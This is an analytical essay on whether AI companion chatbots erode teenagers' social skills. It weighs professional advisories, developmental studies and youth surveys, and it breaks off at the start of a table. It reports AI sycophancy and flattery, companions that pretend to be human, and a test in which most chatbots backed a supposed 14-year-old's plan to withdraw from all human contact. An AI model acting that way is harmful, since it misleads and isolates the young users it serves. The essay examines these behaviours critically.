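# Do AI companions erode adolescents' social skills?

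## The claim and the professional bodies behind it

Many psychologists, psychiatrists and pediatricians argue that AI companions, which are always available and nearly always agreeable, leave teenagers with less practice at real relationships. As a result, they say, teenagers grow up worse at social skills such as reading another person's feelings, settling a disagreement or making up after a quarrel.

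An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the professional body of US pediatricians, uses the term only for products such as Character.AI and Replika, whose makers set out to create an emotional connection with the user. It classes ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude separately as general-purpose chatbots, which people use for tasks such as homework and searches. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a teenager who asks ChatGPT to correct an essay can also confide in it. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Common Sense Media's survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, gave respondents a definition that included ChatGPT and Claude when used as companions. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, uses a broader term, "social AI", for any online tool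 that runs on a large language model and mimics human social behavior, from a search assistant that opens with "Sure thing!" to a chatbot used for sexual role-play.

Chatbot use is now common among young people. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (October 2026) reports that most young people say they turn to chatbots for homework and also when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. Because the headline figure covers all of these uses, it is a poor guide to how many have anything like a relationship with a chatbot.

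Social skills are learned abilities for dealing with people. In a tip sheet from Children and Screens, a US organization that advises parents on digital media, Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina (UNC), sorts them into four groups. Behavioral skills include helping others and forming or ending a relationship. Cognitive skills include taking another person's perspective and working out the norms of an unfamiliar group. Emotional skills include regulating one's own feelings, and communicative skills include stating a need and managing a conflict. None of the groups includes loneliness or low mood. A lonely teenager may still be good with people, so a study of mood is at best indirect evidence about social skills.

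The sources also cover different ages. The American Psychological Association (APA) counts adolescence as roughly 10 to 25. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker mean 13 to 17, and the AAP was answering a question about patients under 15 in particular. An experiment on college students is therefore evidence about adolescents by the APA's range, but about adults by the other two.

Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes an article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* by Thao Ha, a psychologist at the university, and her co-authors, two of them high school students. The article names two ways the harm might come about. "Relational displacement" happens when a young person gives a chatbot time or confidences that would otherwise have gone to people. "Maladaptive relational learning" happens when a young person comes to expect from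 friends and partners the constant validation that a chatbot gives. This second concern is based on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Both concerns are based on a belief in the value of friction, meaning the disagreement, misunderstanding, delay and possible rejection that come with human relationships. Stanford Medicine (2025) called the relationships that companions offer "frictionless", and most expert statements on the subject use that word or a similar one.

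### A conditional advisory and a firmer testimony

The APA, which represents more than 173,000 psychologists, students and affiliates, published its position on June 3, 2025. Mitch Prinstein, its chief of psychology, led the work, according to the UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* (2025). The panel that wrote it included Dorothy Espelage, who studies bullying. According to the Wellesley Centers for Women's *Talking to AI*, it also included Linda Charmaraman, who directs a research lab on youth and media. Both had worked on the APA's earlier advice about social media, and in the new document the panel urges everyone involved not to repeat the mistakes made with social media.

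The American Psychological Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being* (2025) covers far more than companions, including privacy, health information, deepfakes and schoolwork. It addresses simulated relationships in a recommendation about "healthy boundaries," for which the panel gave two reasons. The first is that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a chatbot's accuracy or purpose. Gallagher (2025), in *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being*, quotes the passage behind this reason, which says that young people "may struggle to distinguish between the simulated empathy" of a chatbot and real understanding, and so "are likely to have heightened trust" in characters that pose as friends or mentors. The second reason, the one relevant here, is that an adolescent's relationship with AI "may displace or interfere with" the development of healthy real-world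 relationships, as Kaminske summarizes it in *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*.

The claim is only that relationships may suffer. Extending it to social skills requires a further, plausible assumption that adolescents learn less when their relationships are fewer or shallower.

Much of the panel's advice was for developers. It asked them to build in regular reminders that the user is talking to a bot and suggestions that steer the user toward human contact. It said systems for adolescents should have age-appropriate defaults, less persuasive design, human oversight and rigorous testing. The panel wanted regulation to protect young users' mental and emotional health, and it wanted parents and teachers to explain that some bots serve purposes other than the user's. It did not tell families to keep teenagers away from AI. It also asked funders to pay for longitudinal studies, which measure the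 same people repeatedly to show the order in which changes occur, and for research designs that can identify causes. This request suggests that the panel did not consider the causal question settled.

The people involved were similarly cautious at the time. The panel called the effects of AI on adolescents "nuanced and complex." Prinstein said that AI, like social media, "is neither inherently good nor bad," and told Alabama Public Radio in *A new health advisory calls on AI developers to protect young people* (2025) that relationships with bots were "potentially interfering" with human ones. Another panel member wrote in Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?*, "We are still learning." She guessed that AI would both support teenagers and crowd out their friendships, depending on how companies design it and how teenagers use it.

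By September the tone had changed. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Prinstein (2025) argued under the heading "Erosion of Social Competencies" that every hour with a chatbot is an hour not spent developing social skills with people. He also called the advisory's central message "unequivocal": AI systems designed for adults are "fundamentally inappropriate for youth" and need specific safeguards. That is much stronger than recommending that products for the two groups differ, but it is a judgment about product design and leaves the displacement claim as conditional as it was in June. Further down the same page, Prinstein himself wrote that fewer human interactions "likely create unknown risks."

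Testimony is a different kind of document from an advisory. Prinstein was asking legislators to act, and he said they need not wait for long-term studies. He may well be right about the policy, but anyone who quotes his testimony as the APA's finding on social skills is quoting an advocate's version of it.

### Restrict or supervise

The firmest advice comes from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP), which represents more than 11,000 psychiatrists. *AI Chatbots* (2026), its July fact sheet for parents, states that companions "can prevent kids from learning social skills" when their minds are ready for them. It makes this claim twice, once about "engagement" with companions and once about "frequently using" them. The difference matters to a parent whose child has tried Character.AI a few times. The advice is clearer. AACAP says companions "are not safe for children"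 and that parents should strongly consider restricting or removing access, and should discourage teenagers from using them until they are mature enough.

A month earlier, the AAP had answered a clinician who asked whether to tell families to avoid chatbots altogether. It replied that this message is "likely not realistic" and not the most helpful one, since chatbots are now built into search engines, games and social media. It listed possible benefits for young adolescents, including "a rehearsal space for relationships" and a nonjudgmental place to share feelings. It advised pediatricians to ask about AI at routine visits, as they would about sleep, and to have parents watch for social withdrawal or mentions of an AI friend.

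The two academies seem to contradict each other mostly because they are talking about different products. The AAP's "not realistic" applies to chatbots of every kind. About companions, it warns that young people may mistake them for true friends and pull away from the relationships they need, and it passes on Common Sense Media's advice that nobody under 18 should use them. The academies do differ on the value of practicing conversation with AI. AACAP mentions that teenagers use companions to "role-play or practice conversations," but only as one of their reasons for using them, while the AAP counts rehearsal with AI tools as a possible benefit. If rehearsal carries over to people, some chatbot use might build the skills that AACAP fears it will stunt. Maheux takes a middle position, that practice with a chatbot makes sense for some young people but the benefit is lost if they never use what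 they have practiced with another person.

Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker stated the claim in the strongest terms, in a *JAMA Pediatrics* Viewpoint published in May 2026. A Viewpoint is a short opinion piece by named experts, and this one is not backed by a professional body. It sorts the risks of social AI into five groups: data harvesting, overtrust, sexual interactions, attachment and manipulation, and dependence, which includes the effects on social skills. Avoiding moments of vulnerability with other people, they wrote, "means that teens will lose practice" in the experiences that build trust, resilience and social competence. This is nearly true by definition, since whoever avoids an experience gets less practice at it. Evidence is needed that chatbots cause the avoidance and that the lost practice later leads to lost skill. Their remedies are less sweeping. They recommend that clinicians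 ask about use without judgment and help teenagers who seek out AI companionship to find offline activities built around their interests, because a lack of skills or friends may have preceded the AI use.

The worry extends beyond American medicine. Shi Daoming, a psychotherapist in the child psychiatry department of Beijing Anding Hospital, made almost the same argument in *AI成青少年“聊天搭子”？* (2026), an August news report by People's Daily Health on teenagers who use AI as a chat partner. Shi said that adolescents who spend long periods in nearly frictionless exchanges with a machine easily lose the chance to exercise their social abilities in real life. Over the previous two years, Shi had seen more young patients who relied on AI as a confidant. But most of them already had emotional problems or another disorder, and they shared a lack of acceptance and support from other children. The isolation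 may therefore have come first, and the chatbot filled the gap. Clinicians can notice such a pattern but can't easily tell cause from effect, because they seldom see teenagers who use companions and get on well with their friends.

### What the statements rest on

These experts all hold that adolescents learn social skills largely by dealing with other people, that AI companions agree too readily, and that young people who are already lonely or struggling are at greater risk. They differ over how much to forbid and, less visibly, in what they cite to support the claim about social skills.

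AACAP cites no sources, as one might expect of a handout for parents. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker give no reference for their sentence on lost practice. The study they cite just before it found that lonelier adults reported more emotional dependence on ChatGPT, a finding that concerns neither teenagers nor social skills. They acknowledge that research on the topic "is limited" and that evidence of the emerging safety risks comes from case reports and journalists' investigations. Nagata, Memon and colleagues (2026) were franker in *Adolescent Health and Generative AI*, an earlier Viewpoint in the same journal. They wrote that "little to no empirical evidence exists" on generative AI's health effects, then argued that chatbots which affirm their users deprive adolescents of the disagreements that help to build social skills.

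Prinstein's testimony has the longest list of references. Those under "Erosion of Social Competencies" come from a large literature on relationships between people, and show that friendships and peer relations in youth are associated with better health, work and marriages decades later. For the effects of chatbots on adolescents, he relied partly on an unpublished manuscript by Maheux and colleagues and on cross-sectional research, which measures everyone once and so cannot show which of two linked things came first. The outcomes studied were loneliness and mental health.

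The AAP drew on a review in its own journal, *Pediatrics*, by Robert Grundmeier and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The researchers concluded that AI companionship might ease adolescents' loneliness but that dependence on it can reduce face-to-face contact. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI is reshaping childhood* (2026), the review covered 55 published works. Nearly three dozen were peer-reviewed studies, and the rest were news articles, blog posts and pending legislation. Grundmeier told the newspaper that this type of review suits a fast-changing subject on which there is not yet much rigorous research. His main developmental worry was that children will form "incorrect mental models of human interaction," a concern he considered most notable in the preschool years. He pointed to news coverage of problems with AI friends when discussing teenagers' social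 lives.

When specialists in adolescent development agree that a danger is plausible, that is a reason to take it seriously, and parents and pediatricians have to decide what to do this year whatever the state of the research. But the specialists' agreement adds nothing to what the underlying studies show about whether there is an effect or how large it is. The statements are also not independent of one another. The AAP cites the APA's advisory, and the AAP, Prinstein and both *JAMA Pediatrics* Viewpoints all cite Common Sense Media's 2025 survey or its press release. Radesky discloses research grants from Common Sense Media. The experts may still be right, but much of their agreement comes from a shared theory of development and a small shared set of new data.

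There is little evidence because few researchers have looked for it. Hopelab, a youth well-being organization, published the conclusions of a UNC team that had reviewed the social science on adolescents and AI. The team described "a field in its earliest stages." Most of the developmental work was about education, less than 15% addressed mental health, and even fewer studies dealt with companionship or social development. Maheux, whose surveys Prinstein cited to the Senate, states the claim about skills more cautiously than he or AACAP does. She says "it's possible" that attachment to chatbots will leave some young people with deficits, either because they never learn certain skills or because their existing skills begin to atrophy.

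## The developmental argument and its weak points

The developmental argument starts from adolescents' unusually strong desire for social approval at an age when their self-control is still maturing. They learn social skills by practicing with one another, which includes quarreling. AI companions offer approval without the quarrels. According to the argument, teenagers who use them heavily therefore get less practice, form mistaken expectations of people, or enter a cycle in which rejection makes them withdraw and withdrawing leads to more rejection.

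Prinstein's Senate testimony and the *Lancet* article by Ha and her colleagues present this argument most fully. Their claims about adolescence are far better supported than their claims about chatbots.

### The pull of approval

Prinstein told the senators that the brain regions behind the craving for attention and praise mature rapidly at the onset of puberty. The prefrontal cortex, which restrains impulses and weighs risks, does not fully mature until the mid-20s. He called the result "all gas pedal and weak brakes." Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, describes the same imbalance but adds that teenagers can reason well in neutral situations. Their judgment suffers when other people's reactions, strong feelings or immediate rewards are involved. In the Center for the Developing Adolescent's recorded panel discussion, *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic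 Human Connection* (2026), Nick Allen, a clinical psychologist at the University of Oregon, said that young adolescents also become able to think about something as abstract as their own reputation, and so can brood on it.

All of this helps to explain why a flattering chatbot would appeal to a 14-year-old, but it doesn't show that using one weakens their social skills. The evidence also concerns approval from people. One of Prinstein's references, for example, is a study of how adolescents respond to "likes" on social media. Praise from a machine may be less rewarding because it does nothing for a teenager's standing at school. Sensitivity to feedback can also be useful. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that it lets adolescents benefit more than other people do from well-structured support.

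### Practice with peers

Friends can teach some things that parents can't. *The future is present in the past*, a meta-analysis of adolescents' relationships, contrasts ties to parents, which are involuntary and hierarchical, with ties to peers, which are voluntary, equal and temporary. Because a friend can leave, a teenager who wants to keep one has to notice when the friend is hurt and do something about it.

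Ha has studied this kind of learning for about 20 years, partly by filming teenage couples as they talk about jealousy. Some couples deny feeling any, some accuse each other, and some talk it through. One partner may lay down a rule, such as no Instagram, and the other gives in or protests. Ha told the Center for the Developing Adolescent panel that by repeating these "micro-responses," young people develop a "menu" of reactions that they carry through life. According to Neugnot-Cerioli, teenagers learn from such moments because a friend's unexpected reaction prompts them to revise an assumption and try something else. Psychologists call the mismatch between the expected and actual reaction a prediction error.

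Long-term studies give this account some support. *Early Adolescent Peer Foundations of Late Adolescent and Young Adult Psychological Adjustment* (Chango, Allen and colleagues, 2015) assessed 184 adolescents through observation and through reports from the teenagers and their peers. It measured how much trouble they had staying close to friends while remaining independent of them, for example by resisting pressure to go along. Teenagers who had more trouble with this at 13 tended to become less competent at friendship by 18 (β = −0.20) and more withdrawn by 21 (β = 0.18). Here β is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation change in the predictor. These associations are modest, but friendship competence is close to what people mean by social skill, and few long-term studies measure it.

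Later work from the same research group at the University of Virginia follows teenagers into adulthood. For *Adolescent peer struggles predict accelerated epigenetic aging in midlife* (Allen, Danoff and colleagues, 2022), participants brought their closest friend to visits between ages 13 and 18. Only 13% named the same friend at the end as at the start, so the researchers were observing how each teenager generally behaved with friends. Those who struggled with their peers showed signs of faster biological aging at 30. *Pathways from adolescent close friendship struggles to adult negative affectivity* (Allen, Costello and colleagues) followed 169 people to age 32 and linked weak friendship skills in adolescence to more negative emotion. These papers appear to draw on one group of fewer than 200 people, so they do not independently confirm each other.

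Two much larger samples give smaller estimates. *The association between parent–child and peer relationship quality in adolescence* (Marabel‐Whitburn, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) used data on 1,117 Australians and 1,512 Dutch people. It compared those who had described good friendships between the ages of 10 and 14 with those who had not, adjusting for temperament, earlier mental health and other differences. Between the ages of 19 and 28, people with good early friendships rated their romantic relationships higher by 0.10 of a standard deviation in Australia and 0.07 in the Netherlands. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.10 puts the average person with good early friendships ahead of about 54% of those without them. Both 95% confidence intervals reach zero, so there may be no effect. The gaps were slightly larger for good relationships with parents, at 0.12 and 0.11, and largest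 for young people who had both, at 0.19 and 0.13.

This is weak evidence for Prinstein's statement that adult health, pay and marriages are each "dependent on" social competencies from childhood and the teenage years. The Australian and Dutch questionnaires also measured the quality of friendships, such as whether friends respected the respondent's feelings, rather than hours spent together or quarrels settled. A finding that good friendships precede good marriages is therefore weak evidence of what happens to a teenager who loses an hour a week with friends.

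The value of friction is harder still to establish, because the word covers several experiences. The case is strongest for disagreement. *Personality Effects on Romantic Relationship Quality through Friendship Quality* summarizes earlier studies in which young people who resolved conflicts well with friends at 16 later had more committed and less hostile romances. The studies it reviews found weak to moderate effects. But *Peer Victimization, Internalizing Problems, and the Buffering Role of Friendship Quality* says that friendships full of fights can cause stress and may worsen the effects of bullying. The case for rejection looks weaker. In *The Associations of Affection and Rejection During Adolescence with Interpersonal Functioning*, adolescents whose teachers reported more rejection by peers got on less well with people as young adults. Settling a quarrel with a good friend seems to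 help, but a teenager whose classmates mostly shun him may lose little by spending an evening with a chatbot.

### What a companion leaves out

AI companions remove friction from social interaction, as experiments on sycophancy also suggest. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, explains the concern through Albert Bandura's social learning theory, which holds that people learn social behavior partly by observing how others respond to them. A companion that always agrees and responds to rejection as if it didn't matter therefore gives its user little to learn from.

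Chatbots differ from friends in other ways besides agreeing too readily. In Children and Screens' *AI Companions and Kids* (2025), a webinar for parents, Maheux made the more basic point that a chatbot needs nothing from a child, so the child gets no practice in helping it. A chatbot also won't leave, and Elizabeth Englander, a psychologist who studies bullying, wrote in Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?* that companions can't teach a teenager to cope with being dropped for a new best friend.

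Developers can change some of the features behind these concerns. Neugnot-Cerioli treats constant availability and reassurance as settings, which companies have a reason to increase if they judge success by how much people use a product. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* lists alternatives, including natural stopping points, encouragement to reconnect with people offline, and a limited backstory for the character. Harm from agreeableness would be a reason to redesign companions, but it would not show that every possible companion is harmful.

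A chatbot might teach more if it had moods, made demands or ended conversations. But Prinstein objected to chatbots that pretend their parents are calling them to dinner, because such lines trick adolescents into believing their companion is human. The more convincingly a chatbot imitates a friend's needs, the closer it comes to that deception. A practice tool that openly plays a role for a set purpose avoids much of this problem.

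### Hours and confidences

Taken literally, Prinstein's point about "every hour" with a chatbot also applies to reading and sleeping. An hour with a chatbot reduces contact with people only if the adolescent would otherwise have spent it with them.

The effect on time with friends depends on how much of the chatbot time replaces it. Suppose a teenager who spends 15 hours a week with friends starts spending 5 hours a week with a chatbot. If one fifth of the chatbot time comes from time with friends, the teenager loses 1 hour with them, or about 7%. The other 4 hours might come from television or homework. The table varies the share taken from friends and adds a second invented teenager who started with only 5 hours a week with friends.

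| Share of chatbot time taken from friends | Hours with friends lost per week | Loss if the teenager had 15 hours | Loss if the teenager had 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| One fifth | 1 | 7% | 20% |
| Half | 2.5 | 17% | 50% |
| All | 5 | 33% | 100% |

Prinstein's sentence is true in every row of the table but reads as if it describes only the last. The right-hand column shows why the same habit could be trivial for a popular teenager and serious for an isolated one. Still, an isolated teenager has more empty hours for a chatbot to fill, so a smaller share of the time spent with it may come out of time with friends.

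Those hours may be empty for reasons unrelated to AI. The Nuffield Foundation's *Social thinning in a digital age* (2025) asks whether the public focus on digital technology has obscured a loss of the relationships, places and institutions that used to support adolescents. It concerns mental health and technology in general. If it is right, though, some teenagers turn to chatbots because they already had less company, and removing the chatbots would not restore it.

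Counting hours also misses what people talk about. The teenagers whom Ha and her co-authors consulted gave small examples of relational displacement. According to Arizona State University, some sought a chatbot's validation after arguing with a partner, and others asked it for homework help when they might have asked a classmate. Ten minutes with a chatbot may take almost no time away from friends and still replace the apology that would have ended a quarrel. Figueroa (2026), in *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond*, quotes a 15-year-old boy who said that without a chatbot he "probably would have asked my mom" about health symptoms. Replacing a parent might matter, given the Australian and Dutch results on parents, but it doesn't reduce practice with peers.

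Prinstein, too, argued that young people are more likely to confide in AI than in trusted adults. He gives two references, and neither title mentions confiding in AI. Judging by their titles, one is a study of social media and mental health, and the other is a set of recommendations for parents and educators of young children.

### Wrong expectations

The concern behind maladaptive relational learning is that a teenager might see friends as often as ever but come to treat them differently. Ha and her co-authors fear that over time this could leave young people more vulnerable to rejection, dating violence and mental health problems. Susana Ortega, a high school senior and one of the co-authors, told Arizona State University that AI is "programmed to like you," and that someone who is always fully satisfied has no obstacles to learn from. In the Children and Screens webinar, Maheux imagined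 a child who believes that friends and parents should be subservient and never disagree.

There is evidence that adolescents' expectations shape their behavior. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Adolescent Social Expectations*, Loeb, Hessel and Allen (2016) followed 184 people from age 13 to 25 and found that those with negative expectations of their peers became increasingly submissive with friends. But the study examined negative expectations about people, whereas the worry about chatbots is that adolescents will form overly positive expectations with a machine and then apply them to people.

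That transfer is the weakest step in this version of the argument. Children learn early that a grandmother will put up with things a classmate won't, and teenagers may learn just as easily to expect different things from chatbots and friends. Their friends also keep correcting them. A boy who expects his girlfriend to agree with him constantly will soon find out that she doesn't, and Neugnot-Cerioli says people learn from this kind of mismatch. Maladaptive learning is therefore more plausible for a teenager who talks mostly to a chatbot than for one who uses it between conversations with friends. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* raises this concern for autistic adolescents in particular, who might come to expect people to have an AI companion's unlimited patience.

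### The retreat cycle

Prinstein also described a cycle in which adolescents who lack the skills for human relationships retreat to the "safety" of a bot, miss the practice they need, are rejected when they try people again, and go back to the bot. Maheux describes much the same cycle in terms of anxiety, with socially anxious teenagers avoiding people, feeling better at once, and never getting used to what they fear.

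Psychologists had found similar cycles before chatbots were involved. In research reported by the University of Illinois News Bureau, adolescents described their views of themselves and their stress with peers, and teachers described how helpless, withdrawn or helpful the students were. Poor self-beliefs affected how adolescents behaved with peers, and the resulting experiences affected their later beliefs and behavior. *The adaptive ecological trap*, a 2026 interview study of adolescents who depend on AI, describes how they first turn to a chatbot when relationships fail to provide security and recognition, and AI becomes a "safer" place for their feelings.

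The same research complicates the argument. If awkward teenagers withdrew and fell behind without chatbots, then finding awkward, lonely teenagers among heavy users does not show that the chatbot made anything worse. Without it, they might have retreated to video games. To support the cycle, researchers would need evidence that a chatbot holds teenagers back longer, or more completely, than whatever they would have done otherwise. It might do so because it gives a lonely person some of the feeling of company, which may weaken the wish to seek company from people. A chatbot may also encourage the retreat. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist, posed as a 14-year-old girl who wanted to spend a month in her bedroom with no human contact, talking only to her AI friends and AI therapist. He told the Children and Screens audience that nine of the ten chatbots he tested supported the plan.

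Prinstein's evidence on this point was thin. He cited an unpublished manuscript titled *GenAI in the lives of young adults* for a link between AI companionship and loneliness in "adolescents." The APA's definition of adolescence includes many young adults, and he disclosed in a footnote that the work was preliminary, but a senator reading "adolescents" would probably picture a high school student. Prinstein also cited longitudinal work in which companion use eventually made loneliness worse. Three months later, Maheux described this effect in adults and said there were no such data yet from kids, though she thought the pattern would likely hold for them.

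### The case for rehearsal

For some teenagers, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is talking to no one. In Mass General Brigham's *Five Things to Know* (2026), Cindy Liu, who studies child development, says that relational AI could be a valid tool for lonely children and teenagers. Ha and her co-authors acknowledge that AI can help adolescents who are rural, disabled or LGBTQIA+, or who have little access to counseling. Englander thinks a companion may help isolated teenagers practice conversation. After describing the risks at length, she ends by telling parents that their children "will probably be all right."

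The case for rehearsal is strongest when a teenager intends to talk to someone. A shy girl might practice asking a classmate to lunch. An autistic boy could go over an argument and ask why his friend took offense, without exhausting anyone's patience. If the chatbot helps either of them have a conversation they would otherwise have avoided, it has added to their time with people rather than displacing it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, acknowledges that companions can help users rehearse difficult situations but warns that they may also make it easier to avoid disagreement, and a teenager could use the same chatbot for both.

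Critics reply that rehearsal without the risk of rejection may not carry over to people. Maheux, who says any benefit depends on practice with people, called those encounters "terrifying." If fear of rejection keeps a teenager silent, an AI companion that can't reject anyone does little to reduce that fear. *Conversational AI and Personal Growth*, a 2026 review, makes a similar point about therapy chatbots. People disclose more to them because the risk is low, but disclosure does not automatically lead to deeper reflection, and the exchange may lack the ruptures and repairs of good therapy with a person.

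This reply is stronger against rehearsal as a substitute for people than against rehearsal as preparation for dealing with them. A teenager who has worked out with a chatbot how to say "I was wrong" still has to say it to someone, but may find it easier. Agreeableness matters here too, because a chatbot that tells him he was right all along doesn't help him prepare to admit fault. Experiments on skills training can test whether the gains transfer to conversations with people.

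### What each version predicts

If AI companions harm social skills by displacing human contact, the harm should appear only in teenagers who see or confide in people less than before. Heavy use alone should not cause it. The chatbot's personality should hardly matter, and a solitary hobby that takes as much time away from friends should do about as much harm.

If AI companions harm adolescents through maladaptive learning, the harm should appear even in those who have as much contact with friends as before. Their expectations of other people should change first, and they should then have more trouble handling disagreement than, say, starting a conversation. A companion that contradicts its user should also do less damage than one that flatters, which researchers can test by randomly assigning people to one or the other.

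In the retreat cycle, teenagers who have poor social skills or have been rejected start using chatbots heavily, and their skills then get worse. If this is happening, the harm should fall mainly on teenagers who were already struggling, and they should fall further behind their peers. If the chatbot is only a refuge, equally awkward teenagers without one should fall behind just as fast. A single survey would find the same correlation between heavy use and poor skills in either case. A longitudinal study could distinguish the two, and Ha's planned study of 300 adolescents and their romantic partners may do so if it tracks both social skill and chatbot use.

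If talking to a chatbot works as rehearsal, shy users should approach people more often afterward and handle those interactions better, in the judgment of friends or observers as well as their own. Chatbots could help some teenagers in this way and harm others, in which case a study that averaged over everyone might find almost no effect.

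## What surveys and teenagers' own accounts show

Most of the evidence on teenagers and AI companions comes from surveys that question each person once. The best-known figure, from Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, is that 72% of American teenagers had used a companion. That figure is little help in judging the effect on social skills. Other answers in the same survey are more relevant, and some suggest that companions harm social skills while others suggest that they help.

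### The 2025 companion survey

NORC at the University of Chicago surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media in April and May 2025. It found that 52% used AI companions at least a few times a month and 13% used them daily. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want," and included ChatGPT when teenagers used it as a companion.

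A teenager who had once chatted with ChatGPT about football could reasonably have reported using an AI companion. Michael Robb, who wrote the report with Supreet Mann, wondered in comments to Education Week (2025) whether some respondents had confused companions with the language models behind them. He thought the true number of users was probably still large.

Several answers support the claim that companions take the place of people. A third of users had chosen to discuss something important or serious with a companion instead of a person, which is close to what Ha and her co-authors mean by relational displacement. About half of them had done so only once or twice, and 4% of all users did so frequently. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 9% said they used or viewed a companion as a friend or best friend, and 8% used one for romantic or flirtatious conversation.

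The answers about time count against the claim. Of the teenagers who used companions, 80% spent more time with friends than with the chatbot, and most of those said "much more." Only 6%, about 45 people, spent more time with the chatbot. But these answers don't show whether time with friends had changed. A girl who had halved her time with friends since she started using Character.AI would still be among the 80% if she spent more time with them than on the app.

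In the survey, 67% of teenagers said conversations with companions were less satisfying than those with friends, 21% said they were about the same and 10% said they were more satisfying. These percentages include the 28% who had never used a companion and so had little to compare. The published figures don't show how these nonusers answered, so the share of users who rated companions at least as highly as friends could be anywhere from about 4%, if every nonuser also did, to about 43%, if every nonuser answered "less satisfying." Even in the second case, a little over half of users rated companions lower.

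The survey's most hopeful result is that 39% of users said they had used social skills in real life that they had practiced with a companion. Girls reported this more often than boys (45% versus 34%). The most common skill was starting a conversation, at 18%. No more than 11% reported apologizing or resolving a conflict, which matters more to the argument about friction.

The 39% figure is weaker support for rehearsal than it looks. Teenagers were asked which practiced skills they had used, and the published answers include no option for those who had practiced but got nothing out of it. The other 60% said they didn't use companions for practice at all. When users could choose up to three reasons for using companions, fewer than 10% chose practicing social skills. Some of the 39% may have noticed a benefit they weren't looking for, and others may have ticked a skill they would have used anyway.

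Robb and Mann concluded that most teenagers approached companions pragmatically, not as substitutes for human relationships. James Steyer, their organization's founder, presented the same data in Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) as evidence that a generation was replacing human connection. The report's figures fit Robb and Mann's conclusion much better, though a minority of teenagers may fit Steyer's description.

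### The 2026 surveys

Common Sense Media has since run two larger surveys of young people aged 9 to 17. The one published in October covered 1,211 people, and 77% of the teenagers had used AI in their free time, with 47% doing so at least weekly. According to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), those who had used AI the day before the survey spent about an hour with it. A typical teenager in the same survey spent about eight hours a day on screen entertainment, so some of that hour may have replaced time spent watching videos.

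Few of these young people seem devoted to their chatbots. Only 11% of the teenagers who used AI enjoyed it "a lot," and the gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other screen medium in the survey. When asked which one platform they couldn't live without, 4% of young people chose ChatGPT. Mann suggested that they may see AI as a tool, like a search engine, or have mixed feelings about using it. Neither explanation suggests that a typical user is forming a strong attachment, but a small group could easily be doing so without it showing in these overall figures.

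The other survey, of 1,204 young people in March 2026, included more questions about personal uses. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 40% of those who used AI had practiced conversations or social skills with it, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of those who had discussed feelings or problems sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people did, and one survey respondent wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend."

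Yet when asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% of the young people chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. A chatbot was the first choice of 14% of those who often felt lonely and 3% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. The young people who most need practice with others therefore seem most likely to go to a chatbot first, though most of the lonely ones would still choose a person.

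Loneliness was also more common among daily AI users, 54% of whom felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or not at all. "AI" here included search summaries, image generators and writing assistants, so a student who used it every day only for homework counted as a daily user. The result therefore concerns AI use in general, not companionship.

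The Jed Foundation, a US charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, asked students more directly about using AI in distress. More than half said they used it when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed (*New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts*, 2026). Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that young people who used AI when emotionally distressed were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts.

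Anderson warned that the data could not show whether AI use contributed to these problems or whether students already in distress turned to AI. The second explanation starts out more plausible, because the survey linked measures of distress with using AI "when in distress", which students without distress would have no occasion to do. A history of suicidal thoughts may also predate a student's first use of a chatbot.

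The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on a large but non-random sample of more than 5,500 students aged 9 to 17, from 21 schools and school districts enrolled with the foundation. Schools that seek help with students' mental health may differ from schools that don't.

### Why estimates of use vary so widely

Published estimates of AI use among young people range from under 3% to 90%, mostly because researchers counted different things. Pew Research Center asked about chatbots of any kind in its autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 teenager-parent pairs (*Methodology*), and Engadget reported the result in *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Three other sources cover only mental health advice: RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), University of Bath's *One in four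 students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026), and *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, a large English study by Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026).

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) draws on records from Aura, an app that parents install to monitor their children's devices, rather than on what young people remembered. Contemporary Pediatrics' *GenAI use among US youth shows wide variation* (2026) summarizes how many of the children used AI apps at all.

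| Source | Young people covered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
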